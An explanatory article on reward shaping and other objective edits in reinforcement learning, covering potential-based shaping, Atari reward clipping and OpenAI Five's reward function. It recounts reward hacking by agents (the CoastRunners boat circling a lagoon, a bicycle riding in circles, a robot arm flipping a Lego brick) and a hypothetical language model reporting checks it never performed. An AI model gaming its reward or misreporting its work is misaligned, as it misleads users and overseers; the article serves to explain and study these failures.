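# Changing the training objective to save time or compute, and what it does to the behaviour of AI systems

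## What it means to change an objective for speed

Machine learning systems acquire their behaviour through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters so that the system scores better on a measure called the training objective. Ideally, this objective would be what the developer wants, such as winning a game or giving correct and honest answers. Often that objective gives a usable signal too rarely, or takes too much computation, so developers train on something else. They reward partial progress, add extra prediction tasks, have the system imitate a stronger one, or penalize long outputs. These substitutions save time and money. Some also change how the finished system behaves, for better or worse, and some make no visible difference.

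### Basic terms

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on a batch of examples. The usual loss for a language model is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, then repeats this with fresh examples. Each step replaces θ with θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and α sets the size of the step. An objective shapes a model only through the gradients it supplies during training.

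Many tasks offer no correct next word to compare with. In chess, for example, the result is known only when the game ends. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for such tasks. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number the designer uses to score the action or its result. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length survey, defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. Designers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

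Policy gradient methods let the agent make many attempts. They use the results to estimate which change in the parameters would raise the expected reward, then adjust the parameters in that direction. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy and each action is choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. The developer might give a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for anything else.

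Such rewards can be very rare. If an untrained agent reaches its goal by luck once in 10,000 attempts, the other 9,999 all receive zero reward, regardless of how close they came. Murphy calls this sparse reward and points out that it makes even a correct reward function hard to optimize. The policy gradient estimate is also noisy, so even an agent that collects rewards may improve slowly.

The reference objective is what the developer would train on with unlimited time and compute. An objective edit is a change the developer makes to the reference objective mainly to speed up learning or reduce compute. A control run uses the same model, data and settings as the edited run but trains on the reference objective. A side effect is any behaviour, good or bad, that appears after an objective edit and is absent or rarer in the control run.

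### Three kinds of edit

Suppose an agent has to find its way out of a maze. The reference objective gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and the agent almost never reaches the exit by chance.

One remedy, called potential-based shaping, is to reward the agent for moving closer to the exit and penalize it for moving away, in amounts that add up to the same total over a whole attempt whatever route it takes. Because the total is always the same, the policy that was best under the reference objective is provably still the best.

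Another remedy keeps the reward unchanged and adds a prediction task. The agent's network learns to predict the next camera image, and the designer adds the prediction error to the training loss as an auxiliary loss, an extra term for something other than the main task. The agent never acts on the predicted image, but learning to predict it leads the network to represent walls and corridors, and those representations also help it choose actions. Every step also yields a prediction error to learn from, whether or not the agent finds the exit. Policies still rank in the same order by reward, though a small network may have to divide its capacity between the two tasks.

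A flat bonus of 0.1 for entering the corridor next to the exit, by contrast, changes which behaviour scores best. An agent with 100 steps can earn 5 by walking in and out of that corridor 50 times, but only 1 for leaving the maze. A bonus of 0.001 would earn at most 0.05 in the same way, so the agent would still score best by leaving eventually, though it might collect bonuses first. Two common changes to language-model training also change which behaviour scores best. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, which makes the teacher's errors part of the target. Length penalties make a short correct answer score higher than a long one.

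Even if a proof shows that the shaping payments and the prediction task leave the best policy unchanged, they need to be examined along with edits like the corridor bonus, because real training runs do not complete the search for that policy. Murphy cites a result that, in the simple case where the agent keeps a table with one value per state, potential-based shaping is equivalent to filling in the table with different starting values. The shaped and unshaped runs are then the same search from two starting points. Enough training would erase the difference, but a developer with a fixed budget may stop before that happens. Policy gradient methods guarantee only a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, and two runs can settle on different ones.

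An added prediction task alters the path of training more directly. The gradient of the combined loss is the gradient of the main loss plus a multiple of the gradient of the auxiliary loss, so nearly every step changes the weights differently than it would have without the added task. If two routes out of the maze are equally short, the reference objective favours neither, and whatever else shaped the network may decide between them. Similarly, a language model can earn the same reward for a correct answer whether its argument is clear or muddled.

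### Why developers make the trade

Suppose, with invented figures, that training on the reference objective costs $10 million and gives a score of 81 on the benchmark the developer tracks, while training on an edited objective costs $1 million and gives a score of 80. The developer adopts the edit because one point is hardly worth $9 million and a little more training may recover it. Suppose the edit also raises, from 2% to 6%, the share of answers in which the model reports a check it never carried out. Nobody measures that share, so the developer would have made the same choice if it had fallen to 1%.

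Economists would call the extra false reports an externality, because the developer gets the saving while the harm may fall on users who rely on the reports or on overseers who have to catch the model's mistakes. The developer's incentive to overlook such effects is weaker where customers notice faults quickly and can switch to another product. It disappears for any behaviour that the developer measures and is willing to spend resources on. The incentive is a reason to expect that nobody checked for harm, but no particular reason to expect that harm occurred.

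The potential savings keep growing because training costs are rising 3.5 times a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Compute for training and other uses was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Calendar time is also a constraint. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, a limit the trend reaches around 2027.

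The most detailed public accounts of the reinforcement learning stage concern Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured about 1.4 million GPU-hours (one processor chip running for one hour) of reinforcement learning across the project. That was 17% of all compute, excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data. At the larger of the two model sizes, post-training (the training that follows the initial stage on general text) took 17 times as much energy for the reasoning version as for the version that answers directly.

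Generating attempts took 87% of the energy for the larger reasoning model's own post-training, and the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The chips that update the parameters sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for text. A change to the objective that shortens the attempts, or lets the model learn from fewer of them, therefore reduces the largest use of energy. Reinforcement learning could also still improve the model after the original run. An update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes resuming that run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This took about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 97,000 that Morrison and colleagues list for the larger reasoning model's separate post-training.

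### The test for a side effect

Determining whether an objective edit had a side effect requires knowing what the reference objective was, what the edit saved, whether anyone carried out a control run, and how the two resulting models differed. The savings matter partly because they help establish whether the developer made the edit for speed, since developers may also change objectives for unrelated reasons.

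The control run is the part most often missing, and comparing the model with itself before training is a poor replacement. Suppose the invented model from earlier reported unperformed checks in 2% of its answers before training and in 6% after training with the edit. The model also saw new problems, took thousands of gradient steps and went through reinforcement learning, any of which could have caused the rise. The before-and-after figures can't separate these causes from the edit, but a control run can. If the control run also ends at 6%, the edit made no difference. If it ends at 2%, the edit accounts for the whole increase. If it ends at 9%, the edit limited a problem that the reference objective would have made worse.

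Comparing one edited run with one control run can mislead, because results in reinforcement learning vary widely between runs that differ only in their random numbers. Murphy warns that this variation makes it hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment. If five control runs ended anywhere between 3% and 7%, a single edited run at 6% would be weak evidence that the edit had any effect. Several runs of each kind, with an estimate of the uncertainty, make a better comparison.

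An edit that speeds learning leaves the model more capable than the control after the same number of steps, and that alone may change its behaviour. It therefore helps to compare the two at equal scores as well as at equal numbers of steps. Even that may fail when the reward is very sparse, because a control run that learns nothing within any feasible budget is little evidence of what the reference objective would have produced.

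A full control run also brings back the expense the edit was meant to avoid. In the invented example, it costs $10 million, against $1 million for the edited run. Still, developers spend heavily on experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 went to development, including trial runs and failures, and that the share was above 90% for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took between 10% and 23% of research and development compute spending at three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about $500 million out of $5 billion.

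Developers therefore have money for comparisons, but they can learn most of what they want to know from smaller or shorter runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that fits a curve to the early part of training and extrapolates it. The extrapolation closely matched the final performance of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. This helps developers choose between training recipes by their scores. But a habit such as reporting checks the model never performed may not show up early or grow along a similar curve, so a small control run that finds no side effect leaves some doubt about whether the large run would have one.

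### Mistaken objectives

An objective can also be wrong even if nobody changed it for speed. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

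This is reward hacking, meaning that the agent scored well on the reward as written but failed at what the reward was meant to measure. Accounts differ on whether it also resulted from an objective edit. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents the points for targets as a shaping reward, an addition meant to make the race easier to learn, and uses the boat to show how shaping can change the best policy. In OpenAI's own account, the reward was the game's score, which the researchers assumed would reflect finishing the race. The game's designers may have placed the targets to draw players along the course, which would make "shaping" an apt word for the game. But the researchers used the score that came with the game and misjudged it; they did not give up a slower objective to save compute.

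This case makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Clark and Amodei remark that developers often use imperfect but easily measured proxies because they cannot capture exactly what they want. Using a proxy is an objective edit if the developer could compute the wanted objective but chooses the proxy to save time or compute. If nobody knows how to write the wanted objective down, the proxy is simply the best objective available, even if it turns out badly. If OpenAI had begun with a reward for finishing position, found it too slow to learn from and added points for targets, the boat's behaviour in the lagoon would count as the result of an objective edit, and a run trained on finishing position alone would be the control.

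## Reward shaping in early reinforcement learning

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate progress to a reward that otherwise comes rarely or late. In the 1990s, researchers who did this to make learning faster met failures similar to that of the CoastRunners boat, although nobody had changed the boat's reward to speed up training.

Suppose an agent reaches its goal only by making 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the designer also gives a small reward for each correct choice, the agent can learn the choices one at a time, and each takes only a few tries.

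After reaching the goal for the first time, the agent still has to work out which of its earlier choices mattered. Many early methods kept a table of Q-values, one for each combination of state and action. A Q-value estimates the total reward that follows if the agent takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards. In the simplest version, the agent corrects each Q-value using only the reward it has just received and the Q-values of the next state. If all the values start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the last of the 20 choices. The second success also changes the estimate for the choice before it, and the estimate for the first choice doesn't change until the twentieth success.

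Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, described the problem using an agent learning to ride a bicycle. If the bicycle falls over after the agent has turned the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, the agent cannot tell from the penalty which turns caused the fall and which ones helped. The usual remedy was to attach a fading trace to each recent choice, typically with a half-life of about 35 time steps, and to divide credit or blame according to the strength of the traces. This carries a reward back over many steps at once, but it does not help an agent that never reaches the reward.

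Randløv also saw an advantage in sparse rewards. The designer has to specify only which outcomes are good or bad, so the agent can find solutions that no person knows. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned from more than a million games against itself and played one opening differently from the experts. A probability analysis showed that the program's choice was better. Rewards for intermediate progress can limit this freedom, because they build in the designer's beliefs about how to reach the goal.

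### The bicycle

Randløv's article covers the simpler of two bicycle tasks, staying upright. At each time step, the agent received measurements of a simulated bicycle's lean and handlebar position, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight. Its only reward signal was a penalty for falling. On average, agents fell about 500 times before learning to balance for 1,000 seconds.

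In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave the agent a destination a kilometre away. An agent that has only just learned to balance is unlikely to reach it by chance, so they added a reward for driving towards it. In their first experiments they did not penalize driving away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

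Retellings of this case differ. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle that rode in small circles and earned its reward for moving near the goal. Other versions put the circles around the goal or attribute them to a reward for balancing. In the original, the bicycle circled the start and was rewarded for heading towards the goal. A reward for being near the goal would have given the agent a reason to go there and stay, but an agent can earn a reward for heading towards the goal just as easily from a kilometre away.

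Suppose the reward was proportional to how much closer the bicycle got to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres would bring it about 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and take it 60 metres further away during the other. Each lap would earn the reward for about 60 metres of progress, so 17 laps would earn more than riding the whole kilometre.

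Randløv and Alstrøm based their diagnosis on the reward function, which did reward circling, rather than on a control run. They also noted that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal and penalized for falling might therefore have circled too, at least until it first found the goal. After that, that agent would have received the most reward by riding straight to the goal, while the shaped agent could keep collecting reward by staying away.

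### Payments that cancel

The next year, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. States closer to the goal might have higher potentials. When the agent takes action a and moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra payment of

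F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with these payments is also optimal without them, and vice versa.

The proof depends on a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel, called a telescoping sum. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

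In the discounted sum of the shaping payments, the terms for intermediate states cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) after N steps, whatever route the agent takes. The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because it does not choose where it starts. The other term is zero if the designer gives the final state a potential of zero, and it approaches zero if the attempt never ends and γ is below 1. In either case, the payments add the same amount to the score of every policy.

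Klassen (2016) gives the same result in terms of Q-values in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem. The shaping rewards lower the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. This holds for all policies, not only the optimal one, so a policy that falls two points short of the best possible score under the original reward also falls two points short with the shaping rewards.

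Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle on a line of four positions, here called A, B, C and D, with the goal after D. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the final move from D to the goal, and γ is 1. A naive designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every move to the right between positions. An agent that goes from A to C and back then earns 6 points in bonuses and loses 4 for the four moves, so it gains 2 points each time it returns to A.

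Now give A, B, C and D potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and give the goal a potential of 9 as well. (With γ = 1 and a single final state, any fixed value for the goal works.) Moves to the right still pay 3, but moves to the left now cost an extra 3. The payments around the loop are 3, 3, −3 and −3, which add up to zero, and the agent is left with the 4-point cost of its moves. The totals for three ways of reaching the goal from A are:

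| Route | Original reward | With naive bonus | With potential-based payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop, then the goal | 93 | 108 | 102 |
| Two loops, then the goal | 89 | 110 | 98 |

With the naive bonus, each extra loop raises the agent's total reward, so the agent does best by never arriving. The potential-based bonus adds 9 points to every route, so the differences between routes stay the same.

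The γ in the formula matters whenever the designer discounts rewards. If γ is 0.99 and the designer adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the agent gains about 0.12 points from the loop, because the gains come before the losses and are discounted less. With the correct formula, the discounted shaping rewards around the loop again add up to zero.

Ng and colleagues tested the method on a square grid where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one and loses 1 point per step. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so each attempt to move toward the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average. The researchers therefore set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. A state eight squares from the goal has a potential of −10, roughly the score the agent can still expect from there. They compared agents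 trained with this potential, with half this potential, and with no shaping. The shaped agents learned faster than the unshaped control, but the experiment measured only how quickly the agents reached the goal.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The best action in any state then has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

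### Limits of the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any added reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy score highest. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore safely add only potential-based rewards. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment. In the maze from the previous section, the bonus of 0.001 for entering the corridor is not potential-based, yet the agent still scores best by leaving.

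The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call the result a partial converse because the proof needs an extra assumption about which states can follow which. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later described the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given environment. This set is larger than the potential-based family, but a designer generally has to know which actions are optimal to tell whether a change belongs to it.

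If a time limit can end an attempt anywhere, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent is when time runs out. The agent may then do better by waiting safely near the goal than by taking a risk to reach it. Forbes and colleagues credit Marek Grześ with the remedy, published in 2017, of setting the potential to zero at the last step of every attempt, whatever the state. An agent that runs out of time at position D, for example, loses the 9 points it collected on the way there.

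The larger limitation, raised in the previous section, is that training may stop before the agent finds the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for an agent with a table of Q-values, the shaping rewards have the same effect as raising each initial Q-value by the potential of its state. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, and a bad guess wastes training time. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance draws the agent towards any dead end separated from the exit only by a wall. If training ends while the agent is still exploring that dead end, it may perform worse than the agent from the control run, even though the optimal policy is the same for both.

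How much the payments help also depends on the learning method. Some policy gradient methods judge an action by everything the agent earns from that point until the attempt ends. Over that period the payments cancel to leave −Φ(s), where s is the state in which the agent acted. That amount is the same for every action available in s, so it can make the estimates less noisy but doesn't help identify the better action. The payments are more useful to methods that judge an action after a step or two, by combining the immediate reward with an estimate of the next state's value.

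A neural network does not store a separate estimate for each state, as a table does, so adjusting its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states. Shaping rewards in one part of the environment can therefore affect choices in another. The network may also be too small to represent the best policy, and Wiewiora's equivalence does not guarantee that networks trained with and without shaping will end up behaving alike. Still, correctly applied potential-based rewards never make a worse policy score higher than a better one. If a shaped run behaves worse than its control, the cause is how training searched for a policy, not how the reward ranked policies. More training would only have made the bicycle better at circling, but in this case it might fix the problem, as might a better potential.

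### Rewards for novelty, and use in practice

Designers often don't know enough about an environment to write down a potential function, so they reward exploration instead. One common method gives the agent a bonus whenever it fails to predict what will happen next, which pushes it towards unfamiliar places. Forbes and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers placed a screen showing random images in a simulated maze. The agent stayed to watch the images because they never became predictable.

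A bonus of this kind changes as the agent learns, so it is not a fixed function of the state, and the 1999 theorem does not cover it. Extending the theorem took several attempts. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting general rewards into potential-based form. In 2022, Paniz Behboudian and colleagues proved that this method preserves the optimal choice only for the first action of each episode, so later actions can be worse. They proposed shrinking the bonus to zero during training. Forbes and colleagues object that this simply removes the bonus for part of the run.

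Their own solution keeps the bonuses but offsets each one with a matching deduction, adjusted for discounting, by the end of the attempt. They proved that this preserves the optimal policies as long as the bonus for a step does not depend on what the agent does later. That condition rules out most bonuses that reward keeping future options open. They tested the method in two small environments, one where the agent needs a key to get through a door and one where it walks along a cliff. Bonuses converted this way kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training, with almost no extra computation.

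Potential-based shaping, the safe form, takes little compute, but many practitioners have not used it. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, observed that robotics relied mostly on ordinary shaping, and that most tests of the potential-based form had used grids and other simple systems. They compared the two on a simulated humanoid robot. The potential-based rewards made learning only marginally faster, but the results depended much less on how large the designer made each reward. This reduces the need for tuning, which is a large part of the work of shaping.

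The main difficulty is finding a good potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to design one by using the agent's current estimate of each state's value. The potential then changes during training, so a new proof was needed that learning converges, which the paper gives for agents that store their value estimates in a table. It also reports faster training on Atari games with neural networks. Some of the best-known systems were trained without the guarantee of potential-based shaping. OpenAI Five, for example, learned the video game Dota 2 partly from rewards for gold and kills. Developers of language models have since faced a similar choice when they reward individual steps of reasoning.

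### Stacking Lego bricks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and put it on top of another. Without reward shaping, the arm would have received a reward only for a stacked brick. Random movements of an arm and three fingers almost never stack anything, so the researchers added rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it.

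They reported several failures that occurred while they were designing these rewards. In one, the agent flipped the brick over instead of picking it up, because the reward for grasping used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down as well as when it is lifted. In another, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking it would have meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

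Potential-based rewards would fix the second failure. The agent would get a reward when it grasped the brick, lose it on letting go, and get nothing for continuing to hold the brick. They would help less with the flipped brick. The agent would no longer benefit from flipping in the long run, but a potential based on the wrong face would still guide it toward the wrong behaviour early in training.

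A control run that rewarded only a finished stack would probably not have been informative, because an arm that never learns to touch the brick never flips it either. The researchers also sped up learning by starting some attempts partway through the task, for example with the brick already in the hand, which makes success more common without changing the reward. They noticed the faults because a flipped brick is easy to see, and they corrected the rewards before training the final agents, which learned to stack.

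### Clipped scores in Atari games

Atari games usually give points often enough to learn from, but one game might give a single point for a success and another might give thousands. Larger rewards produce larger gradients, so a step size that works for the first game can make training unstable in the second. When DeepMind built DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the images on the screen, it limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a technique called reward clipping. DeepMind could then use the same learning settings for all the games, which saved the work and compute of tuning each one separately.

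In most games, reward clipping changes the objective from scoring as many points as possible to scoring as often as possible. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600. After clipping, each is worth 1. Catching four ghosts in a row earns 3,000 points, as much as 300 pellets, but an agent trained with clipping receives the same reward as for eating four pellets.

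Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, found a way to train on the actual scores without tuning for each game. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks the average and spread of the values the network has to predict and rescales them to a standard range. Each time the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original units. The researchers compared two versions of Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 games. One was the standard version with clipped rewards, and the other used unclipped rewards with Pop-Art.

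The two agents performed similarly overall. The unclipped agent did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero. But they sometimes played very differently. According to DeepMind's later account of Pop-Art, the unclipped agent in Ms. Pac-Man hunted ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent, which ate pellets and did not chase the ghosts.

In Time Pilot, an aerial shooting game, the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and ignored the large mothership. The unclipped agent quickly attacked the mothership, which earned it many points and took it to the next level. Yet the clipped agent scored more in the long run, because its steadier strategy was safer.

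Van Hasselt and colleagues suggested that short-sightedness explains results like this. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99. At 15 decisions a second, a reward 12 seconds away counts for only about 16% of its value, so the unclipped agent had little reason to avoid a level where it would later die. Discounting, like clipping, makes the training objective differ from the total score, and in Time Pilot clipping happened to offset some of the harm from discounting.

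The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, but the unclipped agent had both the original rewards and Pop-Art, so some of the differences in score may come from Pop-Art's rescaling. The change in Ms. Pac-Man is easier to attribute to clipping, because clipping removes the differences in reward size that make ghosts worth chasing. An unclipped agent without Pop-Art would have been the exact control, but with one step size for all 57 games, it would probably have learned some of them too badly to show what the original scores encourage.

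## OpenAI Five: rewards for gold and kills as well as wins

Atari games award points throughout play, but a match of the video game Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes and its only result is a win or a loss. Two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience, largely from killing enemy heroes and small computer-controlled units.

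OpenAI trained OpenAI Five from June 2018 to April 2019. The system controlled a whole team with five copies of one neural network of about 159 million parameters, and took about 20,000 steps per match. It learned by playing against itself, with a fifth of the matches against older versions. OpenAI (2019) put its total experience at about 45,000 years of play. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules chose which items it bought.

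In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) say their goal was to maximize the probability of beating professional players. To the training objective, they added rewards for gold, kills, destroyed buildings and other signs of progress. They chose these rewards at the start, based on their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

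### The reward function

The main rewards were:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | The hero who gained them |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, plus the reward for gold and experience | The hero who made the kill |
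| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |

The separate entry for kills is negative because a kill already brings a lot of gold and experience. If a kill brought 300 of each, for example, the hero would receive 1.8 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.8 points.

Berner and colleagues then subtracted the average reward of the five opponents from each hero's reward. dfarhi, a member of the team, explained in *Dota Reward Function* (2018) that this keeps the two teams from finding situations that benefit both. In most training matches the same network played both sides, so the teams could otherwise have avoided each other while both collected gold. After the subtraction, equal gains cancel. A team also gets credit for saving a tower, because its opponents miss the reward for destroying it.

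Heroes become so powerful late in a match that they collect most of their rewards then, and training would otherwise have concentrated on that stage. The researchers therefore also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10 min), where T is the time since the match began. Gaining 1,000 gold earns 6 points at the start, 3.6 after 10 minutes and 1.3 after 30. In the version that dfarhi described in 2018, the factor applied to winning as well. A win, including the destruction of the main building, was worth 10 points before scaling, so it earned 3.6 points after 20 minutes and 1 after 45.

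Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that the guarantee that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply. As in potential-based shaping, each reward in dfarhi's description is the increase in a running score from one moment to the next. But the gold score never falls, and nothing subtracts the points when the match ends. A team that collects more gold before winning may therefore receive more reward than a winning team that collects less. The adjustment for the match clock also prevents gains and losses at different times from cancelling exactly.

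### Team spirit

The researchers changed two other parts of the objective during training. One was team spirit, written τ, which sets how much of its reward each hero shares with its team. If ρ_i is the reward that hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average over its team, the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Suppose that hero A dies early in a match, which costs 1 point, and that this allows hero B to collect 500 gold, worth 3 points. The other three heroes earn nothing, so the average is 0.4. Leaving aside the opponents' rewards, the five heroes receive:

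| Hero | Own reward | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.58 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 2.22 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| C, D and E (each) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

The team's total is 2 points in every column. Training discourages hero A from making the sacrifice when τ is 0.3, but encourages the sacrifice once τ exceeds about 0.71.

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, since a team wins or loses together. But a hero who shares everything is also rewarded for actions it had no part in, and this noise slows early learning. They therefore changed the objective temporarily, starting OpenAI Five at τ = 0.3 and raising it to 1 over the course of training.

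The researchers tested several values of τ in short, small-scale runs and rated the agents with TrueSkill, which estimates skill from match results. On their scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0, and an agent rated about 8.3 points above another wins 80% of their games. Below a rating of 125, agents with no shared reward learned fastest. By a rating of 150, the best value of τ was 0.5. The researchers expected full sharing to be best later on, but these runs were too short to show it. They also measured only skill, so the results don't show whether a low τ makes heroes less willing to help each other.

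### A longer view of the future

The other setting was the discount factor γ. Berner and colleagues expressed it as a horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is now the 0.133 seconds of game time between actions. They lengthened OpenAI Five's horizon from 60 to 840 seconds. A reward ten minutes away keeps less than 0.01% of its value with a 60-second horizon, about 4% with 180 seconds and 49% with 840. So for most of a match, an agent with a short horizon learns almost entirely from gold, kills and buildings.

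The researchers took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the starting agent than continued training at 180 seconds. The gains diminished as the horizon grew but continued up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. Keeping a short horizon would therefore have limited the agent once it was skilled, even if it helped early in training.

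With a longer horizon, agents also lose less reward by postponing a win. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which uses a similar reward in a simpler strategy game, notes that agents can earn more from other useful actions than from winning outright. Suppose a Dota team can win at the 30-minute mark, and each of its heroes is gaining 500 more gold a minute than its opponents. Waiting one minute would earn each hero roughly 0.6 points. With a 180-second horizon, the delay would reduce the value of winning and destroying the main building by about 1.8 points, so the team does better by winning at once. With an 840-second horizon, the reduction is only about 0.5 points, so the team does slightly better by waiting if it runs no risk of losing its lead. Berner and colleagues report no such stalling, and OpenAI Five won its second game against OG in under 21 minutes.

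### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI twice trained agents with no reward except for winning or losing. The earlier test used a version of Dota 2 with one hero on each side. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual and that its progress levelled off somewhat partway through. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of semi-professional players, against 90 for the best agent with shaped rewards. (Ratings in the one-hero game are not comparable with those in the full game.)

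Berner and colleagues later ran a small-scale control for the five-hero game, in which they rewarded an agent only for winning. To their surprise, it reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat a hand-written bot rated at about 100. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG was rated 254. The win-only agent needed far more play than the baseline with shaped rewards to reach a given rating. After watching its games, the researchers judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

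The win-only agent also had a longer horizon than the baseline, one hour instead of 180 seconds. It needed a long horizon because at 180 seconds, a win half an hour away would count for less than 0.01% of its value. A third run with shaped rewards and a one-hour horizon would have helped separate the effects of the two changes, but Berner and colleagues report no such run.

Removing the other rewards also made team spirit (τ) irrelevant, because every hero on a team receives the same reward for winning and averaging those rewards changes nothing. The win-only heroes were in effect training with fully shared rewards, while the baseline used τ = 0.3. This may be part of the reason the win-only heroes learned to coordinate their fights.

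The opening may have been weak because the agent lacked shaped rewards, which give credit for gold from the first minute and, through the 0.6 factor, give the opening extra weight. An agent that learns only from results may also master the opening last, because it is furthest from the result. A comparison at equal ratings, with measurements such as gold after ten minutes, could have shown whether the difference reflected more than lower overall skill. The difference in speed is better established, because the ratings of four baseline runs with identical settings varied by only about 2 points.

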